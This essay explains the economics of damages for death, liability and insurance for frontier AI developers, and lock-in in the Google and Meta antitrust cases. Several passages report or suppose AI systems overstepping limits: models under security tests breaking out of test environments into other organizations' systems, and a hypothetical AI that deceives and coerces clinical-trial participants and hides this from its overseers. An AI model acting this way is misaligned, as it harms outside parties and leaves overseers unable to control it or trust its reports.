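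The same parents put prices on small risks to their children all the time. They buy one car seat instead of a safer and more expensive one, or drive to the beach when they could stay at home. Cooter uses these choices to calculate damages with the Hand rule, which Judge Learned Hand stated in a 1947 case about a barge. Under this rule, a person is careless if she fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than p × L, where p is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Courts normally use the rule to decide whether someone was careless. Cooter turns it round. He takes a precaution that most people agree is just worth its cost, and solves for the loss:

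L = B/p.

If a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the risk of accidental death by 1 in 10,000, then damages for a wrongful death should be $100 ÷ (1/10,000) = $1 million.

In another example, an employer accidentally exposes a worker to a chemical that raises his chance of dying from lung cancer in twenty years from 1% to 2%. The worker would have paid $15,000 to avoid this. He spends $3,000 on moving house and higher insurance premiums, and suffers anxiety that he would have paid $5,000 to avoid. The remaining $7,000 is what Cooter calls the cost of pure risk, because the worker would want to avoid the risk even if it never worried him. If he then dies, the formula divides $15,000 by the 0.01 increase in risk to give damages of $1.5 million, although no sum would have persuaded him to accept certain death.

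The formula puts a price on the risk of death but does not restore a life. If 10,000 people each spend $100 on a smoke alarm that reduces their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they spend $1 million and prevent one death on average. None of them has agreed to die for $1 million, and it would be odd to expect anyone to. Cooter accepts this, arguing that money can compensate for a low risk of death but that compensation becomes impossible as the probability rises towards certainty. He adds that anyone who imposes so high a risk on others is usually grossly negligent or acting deliberately, and deserves punishment as well.

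Cooter nevertheless thinks the damages he proposes could be fair to victims as well as efficient. If people could insure themselves perfectly and sell their future legal claims, each of the 10,000 residents could sell the right to $1 million of damages for about $100 and spend the money while still alive. Everyone, including the person who later died, would then be paid for bearing the risk. But markets in such claims face legal obstacles, which Cooter wants to remove, and without these markets the money still goes to the victim's heirs.

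Economists call the ratio B/p the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use it to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023 prices, and it regularly raises the figure for inflation and income growth. At that value, a reasonable person would pay $1,320 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 10,000, rather than the $100 in Cooter's illustration.

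Courts have awarded much less than the official values. In 1994 the federal highway authorities put the cost of a road death at about $2.5 million. Cooter reports a survey of state courts two years later, in which the median award was $927,125 in 28 successful motor-vehicle cases with a wrongful-death claim and $725,825 in 44 medical cases. These figures are rough, because the sample is small and some accidents killed more than one person, but they suggest that Cooter's approach would raise typical awards considerably.

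The economist Kip Viscusi, who has produced many of the estimates of the value of a statistical life, thinks agencies should use them to decide how much safety to require, but courts should not use them to compensate families. Hardly any parent would buy a $13 million life-insurance policy on a child, because the money would be of little use to her after the child's death. A court that awards $13 million is in effect making her buy that policy. If Viscusi is right, the amount needed to deter a wrongdoer can be much larger than the amount a family would want as compensation, so no single award can be correct for both purposes.

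### Relying on the threat of payment

Someone could accept all of this and still think that irreversibility matters much less than it seems to. On this view, damages for a death do most of their work before anyone dies. If companies know that they will owe $13 million for each person they kill, they will take care not to kill people, and there will be few deaths for anyone to wish undone. The argument depends on five premises:

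1. Before it acts, a potential wrongdoer estimates the risk correctly and compares the cost of precautions with the damages it expects to pay.
2. Courts set damages high enough to cover the whole harm and to make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability.
3. The wrongdoer can afford to pay.
4. The payment comes soon enough to affect the decision.
5. After the harm, somebody is left to sue, and a court is left to make the wrongdoer pay.

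If all five hold, a wrongdoer that wants to minimize its costs will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This is a serious argument, and it does not assume that money can replace a life. Deterrence works best when nobody ever has to pay damages. The argument is also hard for critics of damages to answer, because no other institution can restore a life either. Licences and inspections can also only prevent deaths, and they may do so less well than damages.

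Suppose that a ferry company can fit sprinklers for $600,000, eliminating a 1% chance that a fire will kill ten passengers before the ferry is scrapped. At a round $10 million per death, the company would owe $100 million after such a fire, so its expected liability without sprinklers is $1 million. It buys the sprinklers because they cost less than that. The table changes one fact at a time.

| What changes | Damages the company expects to pay | Does it buy the sprinklers? |
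|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| It thinks the risk of fire is 0.1% | $100,000 | No |
| It has a 50% chance of escaping liability | $500,000 | No |
| It owns only $30 million | $300,000 | No |
| It pays ten years later, and could earn 10% a year meanwhile | $386,000 | No |

Even in the first row, the company buys the sprinklers only because they are cheap enough. If they cost $1.2 million, it would leave them out and accept a 1% chance of killing ten people, even though every premise was true. An economist would call this efficient, and most people would say the same of a road without crash barriers on every bend. But it means that well-set damages prevent only the deaths that are cheap enough to prevent.

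**A company's mistaken estimate of the risk** is hard for courts to offset. They could raise the award to $1 billion, so that a company that underestimates the risk tenfold would still buy the sprinklers. But they would have to know in advance how wrong companies tend to be, and companies that estimated the risk correctly would then spend far too much on precautions.

When a wrongdoer might escape liability, the standard solution is for the court to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance of being held liable. (Economists usually write this as 1/p, but p has another meaning in the Hand rule.) If q is one half, the ferry company should owe $200 million after a fire, just as the broadband company needed to pay twice its gain when regulators caught half of such fees.

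Setting the multiplier requires a good estimate of q, which is hard to get because nobody counts unnoticed cases. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), two of the three had not noticed. If only the victim that noticed had sued, the right multiplier would have been three, but three cases are too few to base a multiplier on. A death is harder to overlook than a break-in, but its cause may still be obscure, for instance if a pollutant slightly raises the number of cancers in a city.

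**Limited assets** also undermine the multiplier. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed wrongdoers that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages they may come to owe. A ferry company with $30 million would lose everything it owns whether the award was $30 million or $100 million, so the larger award deters it no more than the smaller one. The company would need at least $60 million in assets before the threat of losing them all justified the sprinklers, and $120 million if it also had an even chance of escaping liability.

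Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. It also has little reason to buy insurance. Full insurance for the ferry would cost about $1 million, while going without costs the company only $300,000 on average because its victims bear the rest. Owners can deliberately keep a company's assets low, as shipowners do when they put each vessel in a separate company, and an AI-run firm might own almost nothing.

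**Delay** weakens the threat of damages because money paid later costs less today. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that several years or decades can pass between the start of a lawsuit and the final judgment. If the ferry company can earn 10% a year on its money, it won't buy sprinklers if it expects to pay damages more than about five years and four months after a fire. Courts can offset this by adding interest. At 5% a year, interest raises the expected cost of a payment ten years late from $386,000 to $628,000, which is just enough to make the sprinklers worth buying. But interest won't influence a manager who expects to have retired by then. Delay can also leave time for more deaths, as when the second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

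The threat of damages can fail to deter catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) imagines an AI system with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. For a developer with $50 billion, the expected loss would be at most 0.2% of that, or $100 million, which is a twentieth of the expected harm. If the catastrophe also destroyed the developer or the courts, the developer would pay nothing, and multiplying the award would not help because nobody could collect it.

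Cooter's formula may also fail at this scale. He mentions in passing that some people might not accept even a tiny risk of a war that destroys humanity for any amount of money. He sets the case aside because it does not lead to lawsuits. That is reasonable in a paper about damages, but it leaves a large gap in an argument for relying on damages.

The deterrence argument is therefore strongest for harms that are easy to notice and small compared with the wrongdoer's wealth, as many fatal accidents at large, solvent companies are. But a failure of deterrence is more serious when the harm is irreversible. A regulator can return the money if a company charges an illegal fee despite the threat of repayment. If the company runs a ferry without sprinklers despite the threat of damages, and ten people die, the payment can only influence what other companies do next.

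### Should lawsuits or regulators govern AI companies?

Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on this threat for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, should support regulation but could not replace it. They point out that American tort law already applies to AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care. Suppose a company's researchers ask their model to write a sophisticated computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The owners could plausibly sue the company for carelessness even if no legislature had passed a law about AI.

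They also see advantages in lawsuits. A regulator has to update its rules as the technology changes, whereas a court can look at what happened and decide whether the developer was careful enough. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency.

However, van der Merwe and colleagues argue that victims will often struggle to prove who caused their loss. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A developer cannot pay more than it has, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to some harms of any size, such as election interference, which injures nobody in particular. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

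Weil replies that tort law should be the main tool, with regulation filling the gaps. He accepts that existing law deters very large harms too weakly, but thinks courts or legislatures could change this by making developers pay for near misses. If a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money and the courts still worked.

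His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive an equal share of that $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

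The 1/q problem also applies here. An award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the whole risk only if every such deployment ends in a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to compensate. Many developers could not pay that. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warning shots, but he sees no strong reason to expect that.

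There were some warning shots in 2026. Mondaq reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. A court applying Weil's proposal would still need evidence that the same failure could easily have led to a catastrophe.

American law is currently an obstacle to Weil's proposal too. To win punitive damages, a victim normally has to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims are unlikely to manage in most AI cases. Judges also dislike punitive awards that are many times the actual loss. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and the ratio in the clinical-trial example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could relax the malice requirement.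 The constitutional limit would be harder to change, although he notes that some precedents support high multiples.

Much of the dispute is over who can estimate the risk, and when. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the true chance was 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the right award in the example falls from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil answers that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it before a failure has revealed anything about the system. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so no regulator can specify the right precautions. A developer that must pay for every harm, even if it was careful, has a reason to look for new precautions.

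Regulators seem to set safety requirements unevenly. Cooter cites Viscusi's finding that the cost per life saved under various US rules ranged from $100,000 for one on space heaters to $72 billion for one on formaldehyde. The numbers are questionable, as Cooter says, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap. Juries are inconsistent too. In the wrongful-death awards Cooter collected, the standard deviation was larger than the average in every category.

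Weil argues persuasively that developers should pay for the risks they create, and that rules written in advance will miss some of those risks. His proposal is weakest for a catastrophe that comes without a warning shot, which is also when paying afterward achieves least. He accepts that direct regulation may be needed for some harms that lawsuits cannot address. For example, a company might publish a model that foreign laboratories learn from, and pressure from those laboratories might lead a competitor to rush out something dangerous. No court would make the first company pay for the resulting harm.

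### Making companies insure themselves

Compulsory insurance could deal with some of these problems before any harm happens. Suppose the state requires the ferry company to hold $100 million of cover. An insurer would charge about $1 million without sprinklers and very little with them, so the company buys the sprinklers even if it owns only $30 million. It also pays the premium now, so delays in court no longer weaken its incentive to buy them. This works only if the insurer can check that the sprinklers are there. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company saves $600,000 by leaving them out.

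Weil wants legislators to require AI developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities could be. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead, could not release its system. He admits this is partly regulation. The insurer would do much the same job as a licensing agency, but with its own money at stake.

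Others have proposed copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability for an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe the limit as the most insurance available to the industry. They note that the Act is meant to pay victims quickly, but that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. They still think part of it is worth copying, because operators might accept strict safety standards in exchange for a cap.

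Weil rejects this model for AI. If the law capped liability at $20 billion and an accident did $1 trillion of harm, the developer and its insurer would bear 2% of the loss, and victims or taxpayers the rest. He argues that such a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate people, but that it removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Regulators at least know how to make nuclear plants safe without relying on liability.

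Removing the cap would not produce an insurer that could pay $1 trillion, however, so a requirement to insure against the full loss might amount to a ban. Experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 warned that insurers would also struggle to price AI risks (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening at different times, but a single flaw in a widely used model could lead to hundreds of claims in the same week.

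### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that, at a hearing the day before, Hawley predicted that companies would give more attention to how they develop and train their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. His example was an agent that crashes the computers of a hospital emergency room, which could plausibly kill people.

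According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

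Some of these provisions could work where damages would not. Criminal penalties partly avoid the problem of limited assets, because an executive whose company has no money can still go to prison. Lawsuits to block an attempted offence could prevent the harm. But the bill does not require insurance, as far as published summaries show, and it would do little about hacking that nobody detects.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, addresses limited assets more directly. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a business that uses an AI system could ask a court to dismiss it as a defendant if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer could not pay, the victim could still pursue the business for misusing the system or changing it without authorization.

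Private contracts may shift the cost of damages from AI providers to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated terms of one large AI provider, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms do not normally prevent an injured stranger from suing the provider. But if they move the final cost to a small customer with few assets, the provider has less incentive to make the system safer, even though it is best placed to do so.

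In November 2026, the law firm found no federal statute on liability for AI agents, although laws on negligence, product liability and hacking already cover some of what agents do. Later that month, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the AI Agent Accountability Act as a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expects some bipartisan support for AI laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican remains president.

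## Market power that outlasts the remedy

A company can break competition law, win most of a market and keep it long after a court has told it to stop. A judge has more options here than after a death, since she can order the company to open up its products or sell part of its business. But customers, data and investment may have already moved to the company, and ending the illegal conduct does not bring them back. This is a form of lock-in, a state that sustains itself and becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts.

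### How a small lead becomes a large one

The standard model of lock-in comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur had worked out much of it earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers who each need to replace an old machine. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but small accidents determine the order in which the buyers arrive. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from experience or users benefit from having the same thing as everyone else. Each buyer chooses the technology that is worth more to her at the time and keeps it.

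Suppose one type of buyer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, the other type values B at 10 and A at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for both types. At first everyone buys their favourite, so the lead drifts back and forth at random. But once B is more than four adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer A get more value from B. They buy it, which increases its lead and gives the next buyer a stronger reason to do the same. If indifferent buyers stick with their favourite, one technology gets five ahead after only 25 purchases on average, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

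The table shows what a buyer who prefers A would get from each technology if ten people had already adopted A.

| B's lead | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Subsidy that would make her choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | None |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 5 | 20 | 21 | More than 1 |
| 24 | 20 | 40 | More than 20 |
| 104 | 20 | 120 | More than 100 |

To win back a buyer who prefers A, the subsidy has to exceed B's lead minus four, so every further sale of B raises the cost. For a buyer who prefers B, the subsidy has to exceed the lead plus four. Anyone who wants to shrink the lead has to win both types, since a sale of B cancels out a sale of A. Cutting the lead from 24 to four takes 20 buyers in a row and about 290 in subsidies. Cutting it from 104 to four takes 100 buyers and about 5,450, nearly 19 times as much for a lead roughly four times as large. If the subsidies stopped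 then, B would still be four ahead and would take the market again nine times out of ten.

Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both technologies alive has very little margin for error. A small subsidy to the excluded technology achieves nothing, while a large one can shift the whole market to that technology and drive out the leader.

The better technology can lose. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes. Technology B is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while A starts at 6 but would gain 3 with each sale. The first buyer picks B, and so does everyone after her. The fourth buyer gets 13 from B, but she would have got 15 from A if the first three had chosen it. Arthur thought something like this had happened with the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Employers bought the machines,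 typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it.

Two of Arthur's assumptions matter for competition law. He assumed that nobody owned the technologies, so nobody could set prices or make deals to keep a rival out. A real company that owns a technology can answer a subsidy for a rival with one of its own. He also assumed that adoption keeps adding value at the same rate. If the benefits level off, he noted, both technologies can survive.

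### Why a court cannot simply restore competition

To restore competition, a court would first have to work out what the market would have looked like if the company had obeyed the law. The judges in the Chorzów case had a comparable factory at Piesteritz to refer to, but there is no comparable market that shows what would have happened if Google had made different contracts.

In Arthur's model, even a perfectly informed court might be unable to determine whether illegal conduct gave a product its dominance. Suppose A and B are level and the next buyer prefers A. If she gets it, A leads by one and has a 60% chance of taking the market. If the owner of B illegally diverts her, B leads by one and A's chance falls to 40%. Years later, B has a million customers and A has hardly any. The diversion raised the chance of this outcome from 40% to 60%, but nobody can tell from the market today whether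 B would have won without it.

American judges treat this uncertainty differently depending on what the government wants them to do. In 1998 the federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft, mainly over its efforts to suppress Netscape's web browser, which threatened its monopoly in PC operating systems. A trial judge ordered the company to split into two businesses, one for operating systems and one for applications. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, but threw out the breakup. The trial judge had relied partly on findings that the appeals court rejected. He had also refused to hear evidence about the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters.

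According to an analysis published by PYMNTS, to win this kind of case the government must show that the conduct made future competition less likely, but not what the market would have looked like otherwise. A breakup requires stronger proof of cause. The Cato Institute's *Microsoft Decision* describes the ruling as favoring rules about conduct unless there is a "significant causal connection" between what the company did and its continued market power.

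A good reason for the higher standard is that a breakup is itself hard to reverse, and a court that split up a company whose success was mostly earned would do its customers a lot of harm for little benefit. But the standard also helps companies that exclude their rivals early, because a rival that never finds a customer leaves almost no evidence of what it could have achieved. The dispute is therefore partly over who should bear the uncertainty. Under the Microsoft test, the government bears most of it once it asks for a breakup.

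Delay makes it harder to guess how the market would have developed without the violation. The D.C. Circuit praised the Microsoft case for getting from complaint to appeal decision in three years, but just over six years had passed since the first conduct the government complained about, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Rules against that conduct might achieve little because the technology had moved on, and a breakup would have to restore competition in a market that had changed dramatically. The judges still saw two benefits in such cases, both of which are forms of deterrence. The cases clarify the law for other companies, and the threat of private damages claims discourages violations.

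### Google's search monopoly

For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that these payments kept rivals from collecting enough queries, or enough data about what users did with the results, to compete effectively, while Google used its own unparalleled supply to improve its product. This resembles the feedback in Arthur's model, except that the leading technology had an owner who paid to stay ahead.

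The case has moved slowly:

- **October 2020:** The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google.
- **August 2024:** Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly.
- **September 2025:** He refused to break up the company, but ordered it to share data and search results with rivals.
- **October 2026:** He voiced concern at a hearing that preparations for this sharing were dragging on, nearly a year after his final orders, according to Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.
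- **November 2026:** The D.C. Circuit scheduled oral argument on the appeals for January 2027, as Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reported.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system later. Mehta thought this was overreach, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restrictions. Google (2025) had argued in its remedies brief that his earlier ruling never applied the stricter causation standard that such proposals required. According to the National Law Review, Mehta found no significant causal connection between Chrome and the search monopoly. He also expected a separation to be messy, lengthy and risky for consumers.

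Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and deals that make payments conditional on keeping a Google product in place for more than a year. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data, and supply them with search results and ads while they develop their own technology. The judgment lasts six years, a compromise between the three Google proposed and the ten the government wanted.

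Data sharing is the part of the order closest to restitution in kind, because it gives rivals some of the data they might have collected themselves. But Google keeps its copy, and Mehta narrowed the datasets to fit the violation. He also acknowledged how little a judge can know about the future of search, comparing the task to looking into a crystal ball.

Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as the deals are not exclusive. He was almost certain that banning the payments would harm the companies that receive them, in some cases cripplingly, as well as consumers. The Justice Department and the states have asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse this decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google will remain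 "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Suppose Google can earn $10 a year from each user of a phone, while a smaller rival with less data can earn $4. If the phone maker auctions the default position every year, Google can keep it by bidding slightly more than $4 per user. If shared data lets the rival earn $7, Google has to bid slightly more than $7, so the phone maker gains $3 but Google keeps the default. Users may switch on their own, and the rival could win the auction if the data helped it catch up completely. The remedy therefore depends heavily on how fast rivals can improve during the six years, and on how much of that time passes before they get the data.

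Google denies that there is any competition to restore. According to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, the company argues that its contracts never stopped device makers from promoting alternatives such as Microsoft's Bing, and that it won users by building a better search engine. Google told the appeals court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins the appeal, the data-sharing order would be overturned too, and rivals have to consider that possibility when deciding whether to invest in a new search engine.

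### Google's advertising technology

The second case concerns the software behind advertisements on websites. A publisher, such as a newspaper, uses an ad server to decide which advertisement fills each space on its pages. An ad exchange runs the auctions in which advertisers bid for those spaces. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading ad exchange, AdX.

- **2008 to 2011:** Google bought DoubleClick, whose ad server became DFP. It launched the exchange that became AdX in 2009 and bought another advertising company, Admeld, in 2011.
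- **2023:** The Justice Department and several states sued.
- **April 2025:** Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained monopolies in both markets, and had unlawfully tied the two products together.
- **September 2, 2026:** She refused to make Google sell AdX, but kept her reasons under seal, as Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reported at the time.
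- **September 16, 2026:** The court unsealed her 106-page opinion.
- **Mid-November 2026:** The parties were still working through the final judgment, and Google had indicated that it would appeal the finding of liability, according to Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over*.

Brinkema applied the Microsoft test. According to the National Law Review's summary of her opinion, she found that lawful factors contributed substantially to Google's position, including years of investment, acquisitions that regulators had cleared and the advertisers Google attracts through its search engine. Whether the last factor was lawful is debatable, because Mehta had ruled that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, though Google could reply that its search engine would have been very popular anyway. Brinkema accepted that the argument for a breakup was "arguably closer" in her case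 than in Mehta's, since she had found that Google acquired its monopolies unlawfully, but she still thought the government fell short.

She also thought a sale would be impractical. The government had not identified a viable buyer for AdX, which is deeply integrated with Google systems that contain more than 100 million lines of code. Comparable migrations had taken five to eight years, whereas Google could fully implement rules about its conduct within 15 months. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* describes an earlier hearing at which she said that such rules could operate during an appeal, but that a divestiture probably could not as easily. Publishers may benefit more from a weaker remedy that starts in 2027 than from a stronger one that takes effect in the mid-2030s.

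Under Brinkema's ruling, Google may no longer make access to its ad exchange, AdX, depend on using its ad server, DFP, or the reverse. It must let rival ad servers receive AdX bids on the same terms as DFP, and let publishers take their data elsewhere. A monitor with access to Google's documents, staff and source code will check compliance for six years. One rule she prohibited had stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's own expert estimated that ending this rule alone would reduce AdX's share of each sale from 20% to about 16.6%, so a publisher would keep about $83.40 of every $100 of advertising instead of $80.

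The Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had won "substantial relief", but it had previously asked for much more. In its brief on remedies, the department called competition in these markets "at best, a distant memory" and argued that only structural changes could restore it. It also pointed out that the Supreme Court had once routinely approved divestiture in cases about unlawfully acquired monopolies.

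The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Google would obey the spirit of the rules. Government lawyers said nobody could trust the company to run the exchange fairly after years of unlawful conduct. Brinkema replied that "lack of trust alone or desire for 'guaranteed certainty' cannot justify divestiture", as quoted in the National Law Review. Courts assume that companies will comply with their orders, and she noted that Google would face contempt sanctions and private lawsuits if it did not.

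In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) argues that Brinkema gave too little weight to Google's record. There was evidence that Google replaced unpopular policies with new ones with the same effect, and that it had violated remedies imposed abroad. Montoya also finds it unfair to blame the government for not having a buyer. Interested companies testified, but said they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal for an acquisition.

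These objections are strongest where the rules leave Google room to adapt. Brinkema struck out a general ban on circumventing the order because it was too vague. A monitor who can read the source code may catch a new tactic, but someone then has to show that it breaks a specific rule, and each dispute takes time. The government had asked for 15 years, but the term is six. If that term and the 15 months of implementation start together, the full set of rules will operate for only four years and nine months.

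Brinkema also refused to make Google pay half of its net revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund, because she saw no connection between the payment and her findings of liability. According to Montoya, part of the money would have helped publishers cover the cost of switching to other ad servers. This would have resembled the subsidy in Arthur's model, except that the leading company would have paid for it. Without such help, the order makes it easier for publishers to leave Google but adds no incentive to do so. More than 90% of DFP's publisher customers use it for free, so a rival may struggle to compete on price.

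Publishers can still seek damages for past overcharges. A group of private cases is scheduled for trial in New York in April 2027, though Perlman (2026), in *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*, reports that Google wants the court to wait for its appeal in Virginia. The publishers oppose this as a multi-year delay, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Damages could repay a newspaper for excessive commissions but would not create the competing exchange it might have used instead.

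Fines have been no faster. In 2019 the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion for restricting rival search advertising on other companies' websites between 2006 and 2016. A lower court annulled the fine in 2024, but in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended setting that judgment aside, which would send the case back, as Digiday explains. Ten years after the conduct ended, the courts have still not settled whether Google must pay.

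### Whether markets correct themselves

All of this would matter less if dominant companies tended to lose their position anyway. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that proven cases of harmful lock-in are rare. Proving one requires showing that people could have recognized a better alternative at the time and that the gain from adopting it would have exceeded the cost of switching, not just that an early accident influenced the result. They think even QWERTY fails this test. Arthur mentioned reports that typists were 35% faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard, but Liebowitz and Margolis found the evidence for its superiority weak.

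They also point out that someone who owns a better product can profit by helping people switch. If a new technology would be worth $3 more to each of a million users, its owner could spend nearly $3 million on discounts and training and still make a profit. Arthur's model has no such owner, so it probably exaggerates how easily a market gets stuck with an inferior technology.

This is a strong argument against assuming that every market leader owes its position to luck, but it is less relevant to the Google cases. Google may well have the best search engine and still have used illegal contracts to stop others from catching up. A company with a better product can win people over only if it can reach them, and Google's exclusive contracts made that difficult.

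New technology could also displace a dominant company that courts can't. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in the Microsoft case that a product can become entrenched once many people use it, but added that the entrenchment may be temporary because innovation can change the field. Both judges in the Google cases thought AI might do this. No witness at the liability trial in the search case testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing talked mainly about generative AI. By September 2025, Mehta wrote, tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they would previously have looked up with a search engine.

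It was not yet clear that Google would lose its monopoly as a result. In the same opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that no existing rival had taken search market share from Google, no new competitor had entered the market, and chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. Google also makes its own chatbot, Gemini, and can promote it to its search users. According to *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* (Koenig, 2026), rivals and academics who support the government told the appeals court that Mehta's "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate both markets.

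Mehta tried to prevent this by applying the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini as well as search. AI companies may also get some of Google's search results. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technical committee overseeing the order told Mehta that this was feasible. If chatbots overtake search engines, the order may matter more for the chatbot market than for the search market that Google monopolized.

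The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta is a better example of a market that changed before a court could act. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whether or not it had held one earlier. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and the FTC could not prove that Meta had a monopoly in a market that included them.

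If Boasberg was right about the market, a breakup in 2025 would have remedied a monopoly that no longer existed. A company could not escape a breakup just by prolonging the case, because the FTC could still win if the monopoly lasted. But the return of competition after ten years does not compensate anyone for the years in between, and nobody can know what an independent Instagram would have become. Competition authorities try to avoid this problem by reviewing large mergers before they happen, though the FTC had allowed both purchases.

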